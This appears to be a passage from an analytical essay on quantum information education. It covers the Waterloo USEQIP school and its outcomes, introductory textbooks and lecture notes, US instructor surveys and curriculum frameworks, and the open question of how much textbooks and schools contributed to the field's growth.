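a(b − b′) + a′(b + b′)

would be either 2 or −2, because b and b′ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The average over many pairs, S, could therefore never be more than 2. Quantum mechanics predicts up to 2√2, or about 2.83.

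Nobody can measure a photon at both settings, so the students find the average for each of the four combinations separately. Each combination requires four counts, one for each pair of results, making 16 in all. The students must also calculate the uncertainty in S, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of photons counted, so counting four times as long halves it. Groups compete for the most convincing violation by changing the brightness of the laser, the counting time or the lighting in the room.

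With the same equipment, students can check what Preskill's readers calculate on paper about half of an entangled pair. Four settings are enough to find a photon's density operator. The counts for |0⟩ and |1⟩ give the diagonal entries, and the counts for |+⟩ and one circular polarization give the off-diagonal ones. The students get very nearly I/2 when they use all of Bob's photons, and close to a pure state when they select from those same photons only the ones whose partners Alice found in a particular state.

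For quantum cryptography, students build a model of a key distribution system from unlabelled optical parts, which they identify using two polarizing slides they can trust. The model uses an ordinary laser, so an eavesdropper could copy the signal and the key would not be secure, but the steps are the same as in a real system. Afterwards, the students have to decide which of several more unlabelled parts are eavesdropping devices.

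On the last day, groups of three to five choose a topic, such as Grover's search algorithm, and try to run it on the spectrometers. They often fail, which Donohue and colleagues think is useful because students then have to work out why, and it is the part of the two weeks most like research.

Most students go directly from the school to more research. They can apply for a paid summer internship in a Waterloo research group when they apply to the school, and from 2022 to 2025, 102 of 112 students got one. With the internship, they don't have to choose between the school and a summer job.

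### Who gets in, and what it takes to run

By 2025 USEQIP had taught 349 students in person over 15 runs, and another 65 online in 2021 during the pandemic. It began with 11 students and now takes 25 to 30. The limit is 30 because everyone needs time with the equipment. About 250 people have applied each year since 2015, and 11% have been admitted.

Students pay no fee and get help with their flights, which matters for a school that wants to reach people without quantum research nearby. Canadian students still have an advantage. From 2019 to 2025 they made up 23% of applicants and 47% of those invited. By those figures, 23% of Canadian applicants got a place (94 of 406), compared with 8% of applicants from elsewhere (111 of 1,335).

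The mix of disciplines is also less even than the open invitation suggests. Since 2020, physicists have made up 62% of applicants and 68% of those accepted, while computer scientists have made up 31% and only 19% (students can name more than one field). The school emphasizes experiments, and selectors consider relevant experience and, for internships, whether a student's interests match a Waterloo laboratory's research. These priorities probably favour physicists. A school that wanted to bring in another discipline would have to check whether criteria that look neutral were keeping those applicants out.

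USEQIP needs a lot of staff for 30 students. A programme manager and a laboratory manager spend 8 to 10% of their working year on it, or about four to five weeks. Two more technical staff help to build and run the experiments. Visas, rooms, meals and other administration take about 100 more hours. Each laboratory session has at least one helper for every five students, mostly graduate students who volunteer for a small payment, and most of the institute's faculty have given a lecture or run an experiment at some point. A university with only two or three people in the field would find this level of staffing difficult.

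Waterloo first borrowed research laboratories for the school and later bought teaching apparatus, which it now also uses for a master's degree, undergraduate courses and a school for teenagers. A lecture series like the one in Toronto needs hardly any equipment and can take more people.

### What happened to the students

In January 2026, Donohue and colleagues looked up former students on professional websites and social media. They found 309 who had finished their first degree, and 231 of them (75%) had gone on to graduate study related to quantum science.

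The paper gives two totals for the alumni who were traced, first 320 of 387 and then, in the next sentence, 312. It reports that 77 of the 312 (20%) work in quantum technology and 114 (30%) are in graduate study consistent with quantum research, but those percentages fit a total of 387. Out of 312, they would be 25% and 37%. If this is a slip, it understates the school's success.

Even if none of the untraced alumni had gone on to quantum-related graduate study, the share who did would still be about 60%. But there is no comparison group to show how many would have gone on without USEQIP. The school accepts one applicant in nine, partly for good grades, research experience and enthusiasm for quantum information research, and these are the undergraduates most likely to do a doctorate in the subject anyway. If 70% of equally strong applicants who were turned away also went on to quantum-related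 graduate study, the school would account for about five percentage points of its 75%. If 40% of them did, it would account for about 35 points.

No one can separate the effect of the two-week school from that of the internship that usually follows. A whole summer in a research group, with a supervisor who can write a reference, could easily matter more to a graduate school application.

Donohue and colleagues also surveyed all 198 alumni from 2018 to 2025. Of the 36 who replied, 25 credited USEQIP with a great deal of influence on their careers. Only 18% answered, and people who remember the school fondly were probably more likely to. Someone may also sincerely feel that two exciting weeks changed their life, even if they would have ended up in the same job without them.

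The survey allows only a rough comparison between the students who came to Waterloo and those who attended online in 2021. Of the 26 who came in person, 21 reported a great deal of influence and the other five a moderate amount. Of the ten from 2021, only four reported a great deal, and four reported little or none. Donohue and colleagues take this as a sign that meeting people in person matters. The figures are consistent with that, but the online school was also a reduced version without the same access to equipment, and ten people is a very small sample.

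Alumni asked to rank four parts of the school put the laboratories first on average, lectures and getting to know other students equal second, and contact with researchers last. Some also complained that they had seen too little of the professors, so contact with researchers may have ranked last only because there was little of it. A student from 2019 wrote, "It's not that I walked out of USEQIP feeling like an expert". The student did make friends, and learned enough about the different kinds of quantum computer to see what research there was to do.

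Some of a school's value may also depend on what universities elsewhere offer. After each school, students rate on a four-point scale whether they could have learned the same things elsewhere in their degrees, with higher scores meaning a stronger "no". The average fell from 3.50 in 2024 to 2.92 in 2025, the lowest in any year reported. This could be because more universities now teach the subject, but with 14 answers in 2024 and 13 in 2025, it could also be chance.

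Waterloo could learn more about its own effect with fairly little work by comparing its alumni with applicants who only just missed a place. It turns away more than 200 applicants a year, and the web search used to find its alumni could also be used to find these near misses. Drawing lots for the last five places each year would make the comparison fairer, though it would take many years to collect enough students.

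## Adapting the material for undergraduates and computer scientists

USEQIP takes at most 30 students a year. An ordinary university course can reach more people in a term, but the lecturer has to teach whoever enrols. When Scott Aaronson first taught quantum information to undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin, in the spring of 2017, he had about 60 students. Most were computer scientists, and the others came from physics, mathematics and electrical engineering.

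The graduate texts were a poor fit for a class like that. Nielsen and Chuang had written for beginning graduate students. Aaronson, in *Lecture notes! Intro to Quantum Information Science*, calls Preskill's notes "legendary" but does not count them as undergraduate material. Undergraduates may also have different goals from doctoral students, who need to learn enough to start research. A programmer, for example, may only want to understand Shor's algorithm and what a quantum computer can't do. A lecturer with one term to teach these students has to decide what to leave out.

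### Five shorter introductions

Later introductions include three books: David Mermin's *Quantum Computer Science* (2007), *An Introduction to Quantum Computing* (2007) by Phillip Kaye, Raymond Laflamme and Michele Mosca, and *Quantum Computing: A Gentle Introduction* (2011) by Eleanor Rieffel and Wolfgang Polak. Two more are free online: Aaronson's notes, and Quantum Country, a set of essays that Andy Matuschak and Michael Nielsen began publishing in 2019.

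| Introduction | Written for | Assumes | Leaves out or cuts short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mermin | computer scientists and mathematicians | linear algebra | hardware and most physics |
| Kaye, Laflamme and Mosca | students from any science | linear algebra | hardware, cryptography, most information theory |
| Rieffel and Polak | computer scientists, engineers, mathematicians | linear algebra | most hardware and information theory |
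| Aaronson | undergraduates, mainly in computer science | a little linear algebra and some algorithms | recent experiments and hardware |
| Quantum Country | people studying alone | linear algebra | factoring, error correction, density operators |

None of the five books requires a physics course. Kaye, Laflamme and Mosca's book is the closest to a shortened Nielsen and Chuang, and most of its pages cover algorithms and their limits. Rieffel and Polak start slowly, with photons and polarizing filters, but they also cover density operators and fault tolerance, which one might expect an introductory book to omit.

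Mermin, a physicist at Cornell, had set out his approach in a 2003 paper, "From Cbits to Qbits". Meyer, Goorney and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Letter QIE-1*, an annotated reading list for people who teach the subject, describe it as perhaps the first paper to propose that learning quantum computing takes relatively little traditional quantum mechanics. Mermin starts from ordinary bits, which he calls Cbits, and writes them as columns of numbers. Two bits need a column with four entries, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11, with a 1 in the right place and zeros elsewhere. The value 10, for example, is

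(0, 0, 1, 0).

Any reversible operation on the bits just rearranges the entries. The controlled-NOT gate exchanges 10 and 11, so it swaps the last two entries and turns this column into (0, 0, 0, 1). Everything so far is classical, and a programmer can check every step.

To get to qubits, Mermin allows other columns. The entries can be any complex numbers whose squared sizes add up to 1, and the operations can be any matrices that preserve this sum for every column. Take a first qubit in an equal superposition and a second in |0⟩:

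(1, 0, 1, 0)/√2.

The same swap of the last two entries gives

(1, 0, 0, 1)/√2,

which is the entangled pair (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. The student has reached entanglement by exchanging two numbers in a list. Measurement still needs a new rule, but atoms and wave equations don't come into it.

Mermin wrote "Qbit" where the field kept "qubit", but the difference hardly affects his readers because he uses the standard kets and matrices. Terry Rudolph's *Q is for Quantum* (2017) goes much further and replaces the algebra with pictures, so that readers need only arithmetic. In their reading list, Meyer and colleagues recommend it for school pupils and students outside the sciences, but warn that its notation does not carry over easily to more advanced topics. Readers who wanted to study those topics would have to learn much of the standard notation.

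### Aaronson's notes and Quantum Country

Aaronson introduces quantum mechanics through probability, which computer scientists already know. His 2017 course had 29 lectures, and the first half covered quantum money, key distribution, Bell's inequality and the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Quantum computing began with lecture 16. Shor's algorithm took up most of lectures 19 to 21, and error correction came near the end. A student, Paulo Alves, wrote up all the lectures, and Aaronson started from those notes for the version he posted in August 2018.

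Readers soon found mistakes. Lecture 2 stated that no pair of coins could have the probabilities (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2) for the four results, and then produced those probabilities with a controlled-NOT gate. A reader asked about the contradiction two days after the notes went up. Aaronson explained that the probabilities were impossible only for two independent coins and that the gate had made them correlated, and he corrected the text the same day. The mistake was small, but beginners need the distinction between independent and correlated coins to understand entanglement.

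Aaronson also posted the 2017 problem sets, without solutions, after a reader asked for them. *Quantum Computing Lecture Notes 2.0*, the 2020 revision of his notes, had grown to about 260 pages but still had no exercises of its own.

Aaronson wrote in 2018 that someone who had read all the notes might not yet be ready for research, because preparing for it is "what a grad course is for". Two years later he told a reader that the undergraduate course reaches the research frontier in some places, and gave his former student Ewin Tang as an example. While still an undergraduate, Tang found a classical algorithm that did nearly as well as a celebrated quantum one. But Aaronson also supervised Tang's research, and most people who download the notes have no such help.

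Quantum Country addresses a different problem for people studying alone, which is forgetting. Every few paragraphs, the essay includes a short question, such as what the Hadamard gate does to |0⟩. Readers try to answer from memory, check the answer and mark whether they remembered it. Some days later, the site prompts them to answer again. The gap before the next review grows after each success and shrinks after a failure. Psychologists call this spaced repetition and have found that it slows forgetting much more than rereading does.

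If the first gap between reviews is five days and each correct answer doubles the gap, the reviews fall on days 5, 15, 35, 75, 155 and 315. Six quick answers therefore cover most of a year, and readers spend most of their time on the questions they keep getting wrong. This should be particularly useful in a subject with so much unfamiliar notation, where a reader who has forgotten what |+⟩ means can't follow the next page. It is less useful against misunderstanding, because readers mark their own answers and can remember the definition of a unitary matrix without being able to use one.

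### What instructors said in 2021

Individual texts show what an author thought beginners needed. To learn how lecturers used these texts, Meyer, Passante and colleagues surveyed instructors in the United States for *The interdisciplinary quantum information classroom* (2022). They e-mailed 116 instructors in March and April 2021 and later shared the survey link at a conference. Thirty-two replied. The researchers excluded four courses with little quantum information theory and analysed the other 28, one of which was still in preparation. They also interviewed six of the instructors.

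Most of the courses required linear algebra (21 of 28, or 75%). Eighteen (64%) required no physics, and 19 (68%) required no computer science. The reason for omitting these prerequisites was often practical. "Carl", a physicist, thought that modern physics and discrete mathematics would both have helped his students. But he said computer scientists seldom took modern physics and hardly any physics students took discrete mathematics, so requiring either would have excluded a large part of his intended class.

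Requiring linear algebra did not fully prepare students. Of the 27 instructors who had already taught their course, 14 said that students had trouble with linear algebra, while only one mentioned programming. Ordinary linear algebra courses usually leave out the tensor product, the rule that combines the columns (a, b) and (c, d) of two qubits into the single column (ac, ad, bc, bd). "Franz", a mathematician, found that his students could multiply large matrices easily but got lost when the same calculation was written in ket notation. One instructor had dropped the linear algebra requirement after finding no statistically significant difference in how students did. The optional review sessions he ran may explain the lack of a difference.

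A previous course in quantum mechanics did not reliably help students. "David" found it a poor predictor of who would struggle, and "Edwin" saw no benefit, because his university's quantum mechanics course began with wave functions while his own used vectors with a few entries. Nielsen and Chuang had made a similar complaint about conventional courses.

Seventeen of the instructors were in physics departments, six in computer science, three in electrical engineering, one in mathematics and one in an interdisciplinary division. Relatively few called themselves experts in quantum information, and two of the six interviewees had started with essentially no background in it. Franz could not easily read the research papers and worried that what he taught might be 20 years out of date without his knowing it.

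An instructor's department did not reliably indicate what they taught. "Albert" taught in computer science, yet he told the interviewers, "I don't give a damn about quantum computation, truth be told." He wanted students to learn quantum mechanics, so he skipped most algorithms and taught Bell's inequality and the physics of building a gate. Franz also taught computer science students, but he tried to include as little physics and mathematics as possible. "Ben" and Edwin thought students should program a real quantum computer, which Carl considered beside the point.

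Textbooks varied just as much, with the 27 courses requiring 14 different books. Seven courses used Mermin, six used Nielsen and Chuang, and nine used no textbook. More than half used neither of the two leading books. Instructors tended to find Mermin too mathematically dense for undergraduates, and Nielsen and Chuang too dependent on physics. Both books were meant to spare readers such difficulties, so no single text may be able to suit both Albert's class and Franz's.

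### "No canonical introduction"

Meyer and colleagues had thought they might be able to define a standard first course, but they concluded that "no canonical introduction to QIS course emerges", although the lists of topics looked alike. All six interviewees covered quantum algorithms, for instance, but these were the main subject of Franz's course and a minor topic in Albert's.

Meyer and colleagues give reasons for and against making the courses more alike. If instructors agreed on topics and goals, authors could write better textbooks for them, and education researchers could develop materials that worked in more than one university. But Meyer and colleagues also regard the field's mixture of perspectives as one of its great strengths. They think the variety of courses helps to preserve that mixture, which a standard course might lose.

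The first argument is stronger because the instructors themselves complained about the books. The second assumes a link between varied courses and original researchers, which nobody in the survey measured. A shared course can also bring disciplines together. Carl recruited a computer scientist to teach with him because he did not want his university to have separate versions of the class for physicists and computer scientists.

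The sample is too small to show how common any of this was, and Meyer and colleagues make no claims of statistical significance. Eighteen of the 28 courses were at large research universities. Only five were for graduate students alone, so the survey is weak evidence of how many graduate courses used Nielsen and Chuang. The interviewees were all white men, and Meyer and colleagues chose them partly because they had written interesting answers. All four researchers trained as physicists. They also heard only from teachers, who may be wrong about what confuses their students.

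Most of the addresses came from the team's earlier study of course catalogues. *An Overview of Quantum Information Science Courses at US Institutions* (Cervantes, Passante and colleagues, 2021) found courses at 74 of the 305 institutions it examined. No single department offered a majority of the courses. A catalogue search shows where courses exist better than a survey does, because it doesn't depend on who replies, but it can include courses that nobody has taught for years. A larger catalogue search, *Disparities in access to US quantum information education* (2022), found the courses heavily concentrated at wealthy, elite institutions.

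### How much the courses had in common

In the autumn of 2022, Meyer, Passante and colleagues ran a more detailed survey, reported in *Introductory quantum information science coursework at US institutions* (2023). They wrote to 449 instructors, asked them to go through a long list of topics, and analysed 63 introductory courses. This time they saw evidence that a core curriculum "is coalescing".

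At least 80% of the courses covered qubits, entanglement, measurement, circuits, teleportation, the proof that nobody can copy an unknown state, the Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm, Grover's search and the quantum Fourier transform. Every instructor asked about kets said the course covered them. Undergraduate and graduate courses differed significantly only on density operators and two kinds of entropy.

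The two surveys are compatible, because a field can agree on notation and topics without agreeing on a textbook. But the agreement in 2022 was mostly about the basics. Density operators appeared in 68% of the courses, error-correcting codes in 71% and complexity classes in 49%. Someone who had taken one introductory course could be expected to know kets and the controlled-NOT gate, but not necessarily any of those three topics.

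The old division between the disciplines was also still visible. Only 41% of the courses listed in computer science covered density operators, compared with 83% of the rest. Shor's algorithm, which had drawn so many people into the field, was taught in all of the computer science courses but only 68% of the others. Its overall share was about 79%, so it just missed the list.

The survey probably makes the courses look more alike than they were. A topic counted as covered even if the instructor only mentioned it briefly or reviewed it. When Meyer and colleagues left out topics that instructors covered but would not put in an exam, Deutsch–Jozsa was the only named algorithm still above 80%. They also compiled the list of topics partly from Mermin's book and Nielsen and Chuang's, so it was better suited to finding agreement on the material in those books than on newer material.

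### Agreeing on content by committee

Some groups have tried to decide what people should learn rather than count what lecturers teach. In November 2019 about 50 specialists from universities and companies met in Los Angeles to discuss master's degrees. Aiello, Awschalom and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving a quantum smart workforce*, report wide agreement that students from different disciplines need one core course, or a short series, to give them a common language. It should suit graduates of any technical subject and would probably rely on linear algebra. They thought no single prescription beyond that could meet the needs of companies that wanted everyone from theorists to cryogenic technicians. This is a sensible answer to the worry about standardization, since only the core teaching would be the same everywhere.

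The American list of key concepts is for younger students. In March 2020, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House science office organized an online workshop to work out what to teach before university. The participants, 23 according to the University of Chicago, agreed on nine concepts. According to Key Concepts for Future QIS Learners' *Background and Overview*, the first defines the field, the next five give the ideas needed to understand it, and the last three introduce computing, communication and sensing. *Preparing students to be leaders of the quantum information revolution* (Singh, Asfaw and Levy, 2021) names qubits, measurement and entanglement among the concepts. The list doesn't specify a teaching order, exercises or a level of mathematics. Its authors meant it as a framework for others to expand and expected that many teachers would not yet know the material.

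It is unclear how many schools have used the list. The 2022 survey can't show this because it covered universities, which were teaching qubits and entanglement long before 2020. Quantum sensing, the use of quantum states to make very precise measurements, is one of the nine concepts, but even at universities only about 22% of the courses covered it, and none of those in computer science did.

The European Competence Framework for Quantum Technologies catalogues the skills that people in the field use, so that a university can compare what its programme teaches with what employers want. It does not prescribe a course. It began with several rounds of expert consultation and has been revised often, most recently to add profiles of the qualifications that different kinds of work require. As evidence that it has been useful outside Europe, Meyer and colleagues cite a study from the Philippines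 that compared the country's computer engineering curriculum with the framework and recommended changes. The study shows that the framework can be used to examine a curriculum, but not whether any students then learned something different. A count of the universities that have changed their courses because of the framework would be a better measure of adoption.

The latest attempt comes from 18 graduate training programmes that the NSF has funded since 2019. *Graduate Training in Quantum Information Science and Engineering* (Abate, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) makes eight recommendations. Programmes should train students in teams, as a start-up company would, let students help run the programme, and plan from the first year for the end of the grant. The paper also recommends formal links with industry, professional development for lecturers, new courses on sensing and communication, graduate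 textbooks that cover these subjects as well as computing, and shared ways of assessing results.

Good evidence supports the request for courses on sensing and communication. Abate and colleagues cite a catalogue study, *Landscape of Quantum Information Science and Engineering Education* (Piña and colleagues, 2025), which classified 514 American courses in the field. Of these, 418 (81%) were mainly about quantum computing and information. Lecturers seem to have settled on computing without direction from any committee, perhaps because the books they had were about it.

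The request for textbooks shows how much the readership has changed since 2000. Nielsen and Chuang gave theorists from three disciplines a common book, but engineers who build sensors and networks still have nothing comparable. Instructors have also yet to agree on a standard textbook for introductory courses, according to the 2026 reading list. It recommends six, including those by Mermin and by Nielsen and Chuang, but omits those by Kaye, Laflamme and Mosca and by Rieffel and Polak.

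The roadmap is too new for anyone to have measured its adoption. Its authors run the programmes it describes, so they know the practical difficulties well but are not independent judges of the results. They conclude that no single graduate programme structure has proved best everywhere, and that the field should keep several. But the programmes don't yet have a common way to assess what students learn, so one structure could be better than the others without anyone having noticed.

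## Judging what the texts and schools contributed

Nobody systematically assessed the field's first texts and schools. Quantum information grew quickly after Preskill posted his notes, but it might have done so anyway. To show that common training helped, one would need evidence that it came before the growth and that newcomers learned from the texts and schools instead of merely knowing about them. One would also need some idea of how the field would have grown without them. The timing is easy to check, but it may be impossible to estimate growth without the texts and schools, because there is only one field of quantum information to study.

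### The field came before the book

Caves wrote in 2013 that quantum information was "Definitely a field by 2000". Nielsen and Chuang's book came out late in 2000, so it could not have founded the field, though it could help people who entered afterwards. In his short history, Caves credits Shor's algorithm, the proposal to compute with trapped ions, error correction and advances in the laboratory. He doesn't mention textbooks or schools, even though he supervised Nielsen's doctorate and presumably had no wish to belittle the book.

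Daniel James's 2001 review of Nielsen and Chuang supports this date. He wrote that research had grown remarkably in "the last five years or so", which dates the growth from about 1996. The book had been available for only the last of those years. James also lists three introductions for physicists from 1998 alone, though he thought none of them matched the book's scope or depth. Christopher Fuchs therefore overstated the case when he claimed, in an endorsement for the anniversary edition, that there had been no book before it.

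Preskill's notes and the Bristol lectures are more likely to have helped early on. A student who read the first six chapters of the notes in 1998 could have been publishing by 2000. But Shor's algorithm and the first error-correcting codes came before both, so even the earliest common training can explain only how fast the field grew from about 1997 and who could join it.

### Citations and reading lists

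Nielsen and Chuang's textbook had more than 39,000 citations on Google Scholar in January 2020 and more than 58,000 in December 2024. It was cited roughly 2,000 times a year in its first 19 years and nearly 4,000 times a year in the next five. Its twelve chapters hardly changed in that time, so the rate rose because more people were writing papers that could cite it. The citation count is therefore partly a result of the field's growth and can't by itself show that the book caused that growth.

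Nielsen wrote on his website that Google Scholar placed the book among the ten most cited physics books. He was pleased, but he warned that Google seemed to count some citations twice and that it isn't clear what citation counts mean. The list gives reason for doubt. It includes *Astrophysical Quantities*, which astronomers use mainly to look up numbers. As one of Nielsen's readers noticed, it omits Goldstein's mechanics textbook and the Landau and Lifshitz series, from which generations of physicists have learned. Researchers who learned about density operators from a textbook seldom cite it each time they use them.

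Citations can overstate or understate how many people use an idea. This happened with Feynman diagrams, which date from the late 1940s and keep track of the terms in long calculations about particles. In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005) counted the authors who used the diagrams in the main physics journals of the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union, and had to go through the journals page by page to do so. In the early years, authors often cited Feynman or Freeman Dyson, who worked out the rules for the diagrams, without using the diagrams themselves. By the early 1950s, many authors used them without citing either man.

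In an endorsement for the 2010 edition of Nielsen and Chuang, David DiVincenzo said that when a colleague asked him to explain an important point, he sent her to the book. David Wineland, who called himself a "mathematically-impaired experimentalist", said in another endorsement that he could open it anywhere and grasp the basic ideas. Their comments are good evidence of its value as a reference, but both men were established researchers before the book came out, and neither had used it to enter the field.

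Early reading lists are better evidence, because they show what teachers gave students. A physics course in Dortmund in 2001–02 listed seven general sources: four books, including Nielsen and Chuang's and Jozef Gruska's, two review articles and Preskill's notes. Nielsen and Chuang's textbook had thus reached a German lecture course about a year after publication, though as one choice among several. The lecturer put two chapters on experiments before the two on algorithms, while Nielsen and Chuang put hardware after algorithms. A student could have passed the course without reading any of the seven sources. Few of the American courses in the 2021 survey were only for graduate students, and most didn't require Nielsen and Chuang's book.

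### Counting review articles

To show the field's progress, Caves searched *Reviews of Modern Physics*, the leading journal for physics review articles. He found 26 articles with "quantum information" in the title or abstract, the first from 1999, with 7,370 citations in total. He then went through the contents pages from 2000 to 2012 and added articles that the search had missed, including work on the foundations of quantum mechanics and on open systems. This gave him 44 articles, 16 from 2000 to 2006 and 28 from 2007 to 2012.

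Caves gives the rates as 2.6 a year for the first period and 4.7 for the second. The first figure is wrong, because 16 articles in seven calendar years is 2.3 a year. (He may have divided by six.) The correction makes the acceleration look slightly greater, but his list of articles tells a less tidy story when sorted by year:

| Year | Articles | Year | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2 | 2007 | 3 |
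| 2002 | 4 | 2008 | 2 |
| 2003 | 3 | 2009 | 7 |
| 2004 | 3 | 2010 | 9 |
| 2005 | 4 | 2011 | 3 |
| 2006 | 0 | 2012 | 4 |

The first 16 articles all date from 2001 to 2005, a rate of 3.2 a year. Of the 28 in the second period, more than half date from 2009 and 2010, and the other four years average three. The apparent doubling therefore comes from those two years. Caves also exaggerated when he remarked that every issue of the journal now featured the field, since the journal has four issues a year and he lists only two articles for 2008. It is also debatable how many articles belong on his list, which includes reviews of optical clocks and of the holographic principle, an idea from the study of gravity.

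The list is still good evidence that quantum information was an established subject by 2012. Readers can learn little from it about training, because journals usually ask senior people to write reviews. Asher Peres and Isaac Chuang each co-wrote a review in 2004, and neither had learned the subject from the textbook.

Caves's list allows a rough test of how much the field depended on the book. If newcomers could work only on what the book taught them, the topics it left out should have lagged behind. James had complained mildly that it barely covered continuous quantities or ways to characterize entanglement, and DiVincenzo had wished it covered communication complexity. The list has a review of quantum information with continuous variables from 2005 and a related one from 2012, a review of entanglement from 2009 and one of communication complexity from 2010. Each of these topics had produced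 enough research to fill a long review, even though none had a proper chapter in the book. The book may still have given the people who worked on them the background they needed.

### Results, money and laboratories

The other possible causes of the field's growth appeared at nearly the same time as the training. Shor's algorithm, the ion-trap proposal, error correction and the first laboratory run of a quantum algorithm all came between 1994 and 1997, and Preskill began his course in 1997. A graph of papers per year can't show which of these brought people into the field.

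In another paper, Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, describe growth with a model borrowed from epidemics. They fitted it to six new fields, including cosmological inflation, prions and bird flu. People in the model start out as susceptible to an idea, are then exposed to it and spend some time learning, and finally publish on it. Some later stop. If E people are learning, I are publishing and N is the total population, then

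new authors per year = κE + ρEI/N.

Here 1/κ is the average length of the apprenticeship, and the second term accounts for learners starting to publish sooner when they meet several active researchers. Other parameters describe how fast new people arrive and how readily they take up the idea.

Counting authors isn't enough to judge what a textbook contributed, because more funding can produce the same increase. If 300 people are learning a subject and take three years on average, the model without its second term gives 100 new authors a year. A good textbook that cuts the apprenticeship to two years would raise that to 150. So would a funding agency that pays for 450 learners instead of 300, if the apprenticeship stays at three years.

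The two cases differ later. If only 100 people start learning each year, the number of learners in the first case falls from 300 to 200, and the field goes back to gaining 100 authors a year. The yearly gain stays higher only if more people start learning each year. A clear textbook might attract them, but so might a grant or a famous result about breaking codes.

Bettencourt and colleagues also found that the number of new papers grows as a power of the number of new authors. If the power is 1.2, for instance, twice as many new authors produce about 2.3 times as many papers. The researchers suggest that a change in the power can signal a scientific breakthrough or a major shift in funding. Better training might change it too, so this measure would not separate the causes either.

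Dates for individual researchers would help more. They could show whether the time between starting to study quantum information and publishing a first paper on it shrank after 1997 or 2000. If it shrank more than in a neighbouring field that had no new notes or textbook, training would be a plausible reason. Nobody appears to have made this comparison, although theses and quant-ph would supply many of the dates.

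Some of the causes are hard to separate because they produced one another. The grant that brought Kitaev to Caltech also gave Preskill's course a second teacher, and Cambridge University Press wanted a textbook because people were already interested in the subject. The field's growth and funding therefore led to training, which may in turn have contributed to growth. Even at USEQIP, the best-documented school, the effect of training is hard to isolate. Of its graduates who were traced, 75% went on to related graduate study, but there is no comparison group.

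Shor's algorithm and error correction probably did much more than the texts and schools to get the field started. Shor's algorithm gave many people outside physics a reason to care, and error correction answered the objection that noise would make quantum computers unworkable. Training is more likely to explain how people far from Caltech, IBM or Bell Labs were able to join later.

### Kuhn on textbooks

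Theories of how scientists learn may help fill the gap in the data. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, gave textbooks a large role in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Lydia Patton explains in a chapter of *The Kuhnian Image of Science* (Mizrahi, 2018) that Kuhn first defined a paradigm as a scientific achievement that becomes a textbook. One example is Newton's *Principia*, which contains firm results but also leaves problems open and teaches readers how to attack them.

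Students learn this mainly by doing exercises, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They begin to recognize when a new problem resembles one they have already solved. A reader who has worked through the three-qubit bit-flip code, for instance, can see the phase-flip code as the same problem in a different basis.

If Kuhn is right, a field with a common textbook should agree more about which problems matter and what would count as solving them. It should also have blind spots. Patton imagines a scientist who has learned that electricity is a fluid and that a battery is a jar of liquid. The scientist overlooks a stack of dry batteries and reports that there are no batteries in the room.

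The first prediction fits quantum information fairly well, since the notation settled and introductory courses now share most of their basic topics. But the achievements that Kuhn originally meant by a paradigm were in papers by Shor and others, not in the textbook, where Nielsen and Chuang collected and explained them. Some of the agreement, including the sign convention for the Z gate, was also older than the book.

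There is less evidence that the shared training created blind spots. Researchers took up the idea of the cluster-state computer, which computes by measurement alone, even though someone who had learned to think of a quantum computer as a circuit might have failed to recognize it. Nielsen and Chuang added the idea to their 2010 afterword.

Karl Popper and Paul Feyerabend argued that research of the kind Kuhn described in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* would encourage dogmatism and stifle new ideas. A chapter on the dispute, *Thomas Kuhn, Normal Science, and Education* (2024), replies that modern science can sustain several paradigms in one field and still train people properly. Quantum information has perhaps gone some way towards this without anyone planning it, since its instructors use many different textbooks.

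### How Feynman diagrams spread

David Kaiser, a historian of physics and one of Bettencourt's co-authors, takes a different view of what texts can do. In *Drawing Theories Apart*, he traces how Feynman diagrams spread from person to person and argues that hardly anyone became good at using them without personal contact. Few people understood Feynman's first talk about them, and he was slow to publish. According to Physics Today's review of the book, the diagrams were like most other skills, which are easier to learn face to face than from articles and books.

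The main centre for spreading Feynman diagrams was the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, its new director, Robert Oppenheimer, took on 60% more postdoctoral theorists for 1948–49. Their building wasn't finished, so they were sharing one big office when Dyson arrived. Dyson coached them, and they took the diagrams with them to other universities.

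Feynman diagrams also changed as they spread. In a blog post about Kaiser's book, *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005), the physicist Dave Bacon writes that Dyson drew them with right angles, as a bookkeeping device, while Feynman drew tilted lines that suggested particles moving through space and time. The difference could be traced through the students and postdocs who had learned from one or the other.

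If quantum information spread in the way Kaiser describes, workshops and visits did more to spread it than anything in print, and people's habits should depend on who taught them. The early years fit this account, since Nielsen and Chuang met at a long workshop and Shor learned coding theory from colleagues down the corridor. Kitaev's independent proof and the readers who wrote to thank Preskill for his notes count against it, but neither is strong evidence. Kitaev was exceptional, and many of Preskill's readers no doubt had supervisors as well.

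Kaiser's second finding only partly fits quantum information. Notation became more uniform as the field grew, perhaps because so many people owned the same book. But the 2021 survey showed that teachers still handled the subject in very different ways.

Bettencourt and colleagues report that the first users of Feynman diagrams learned from one another, and that a new generation of textbooks later brought the diagrams to many more graduate students. The number of American physics graduate students was also doubling about every six years, so the diagrams would have gained users anyway. Quantum information seems to have spread in much the same way, first through a few well-connected groups and then through a widely used textbook. If so, Kaiser's account fits the years before 2000 better, and Kuhn's fits the years since. The textbook most likely helped people who had no expert colleague like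 Dyson to learn from.

### Did the canon narrow the field?

A canon, the few texts that most newcomers are expected to read, could also have done some harm by drawing attention away from what it left out. The usual complaint about Nielsen and Chuang's textbook is that only one of its twelve chapters covers hardware. James, who approved of the emphasis on theory, thought that chapter would interest readers in hardware and send them to other sources. He didn't claim that the book would turn anyone away from experiments.

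Experimental work continued. Judging by their titles, at least 15 of the 44 review articles on Caves's list are about particular physical systems, such as trapped ions, quantum dots and superconducting circuits. That is about a third, a much larger share than the book gave them. Wineland's endorsement also suggests that experimentalists could get what they needed from a mostly theoretical book.

The evidence of a narrow emphasis is better for teaching than for research, since most American courses neglect sensing and communication. The books may be one reason, but lecturers may equally have taught computing because their students had signed up for it.

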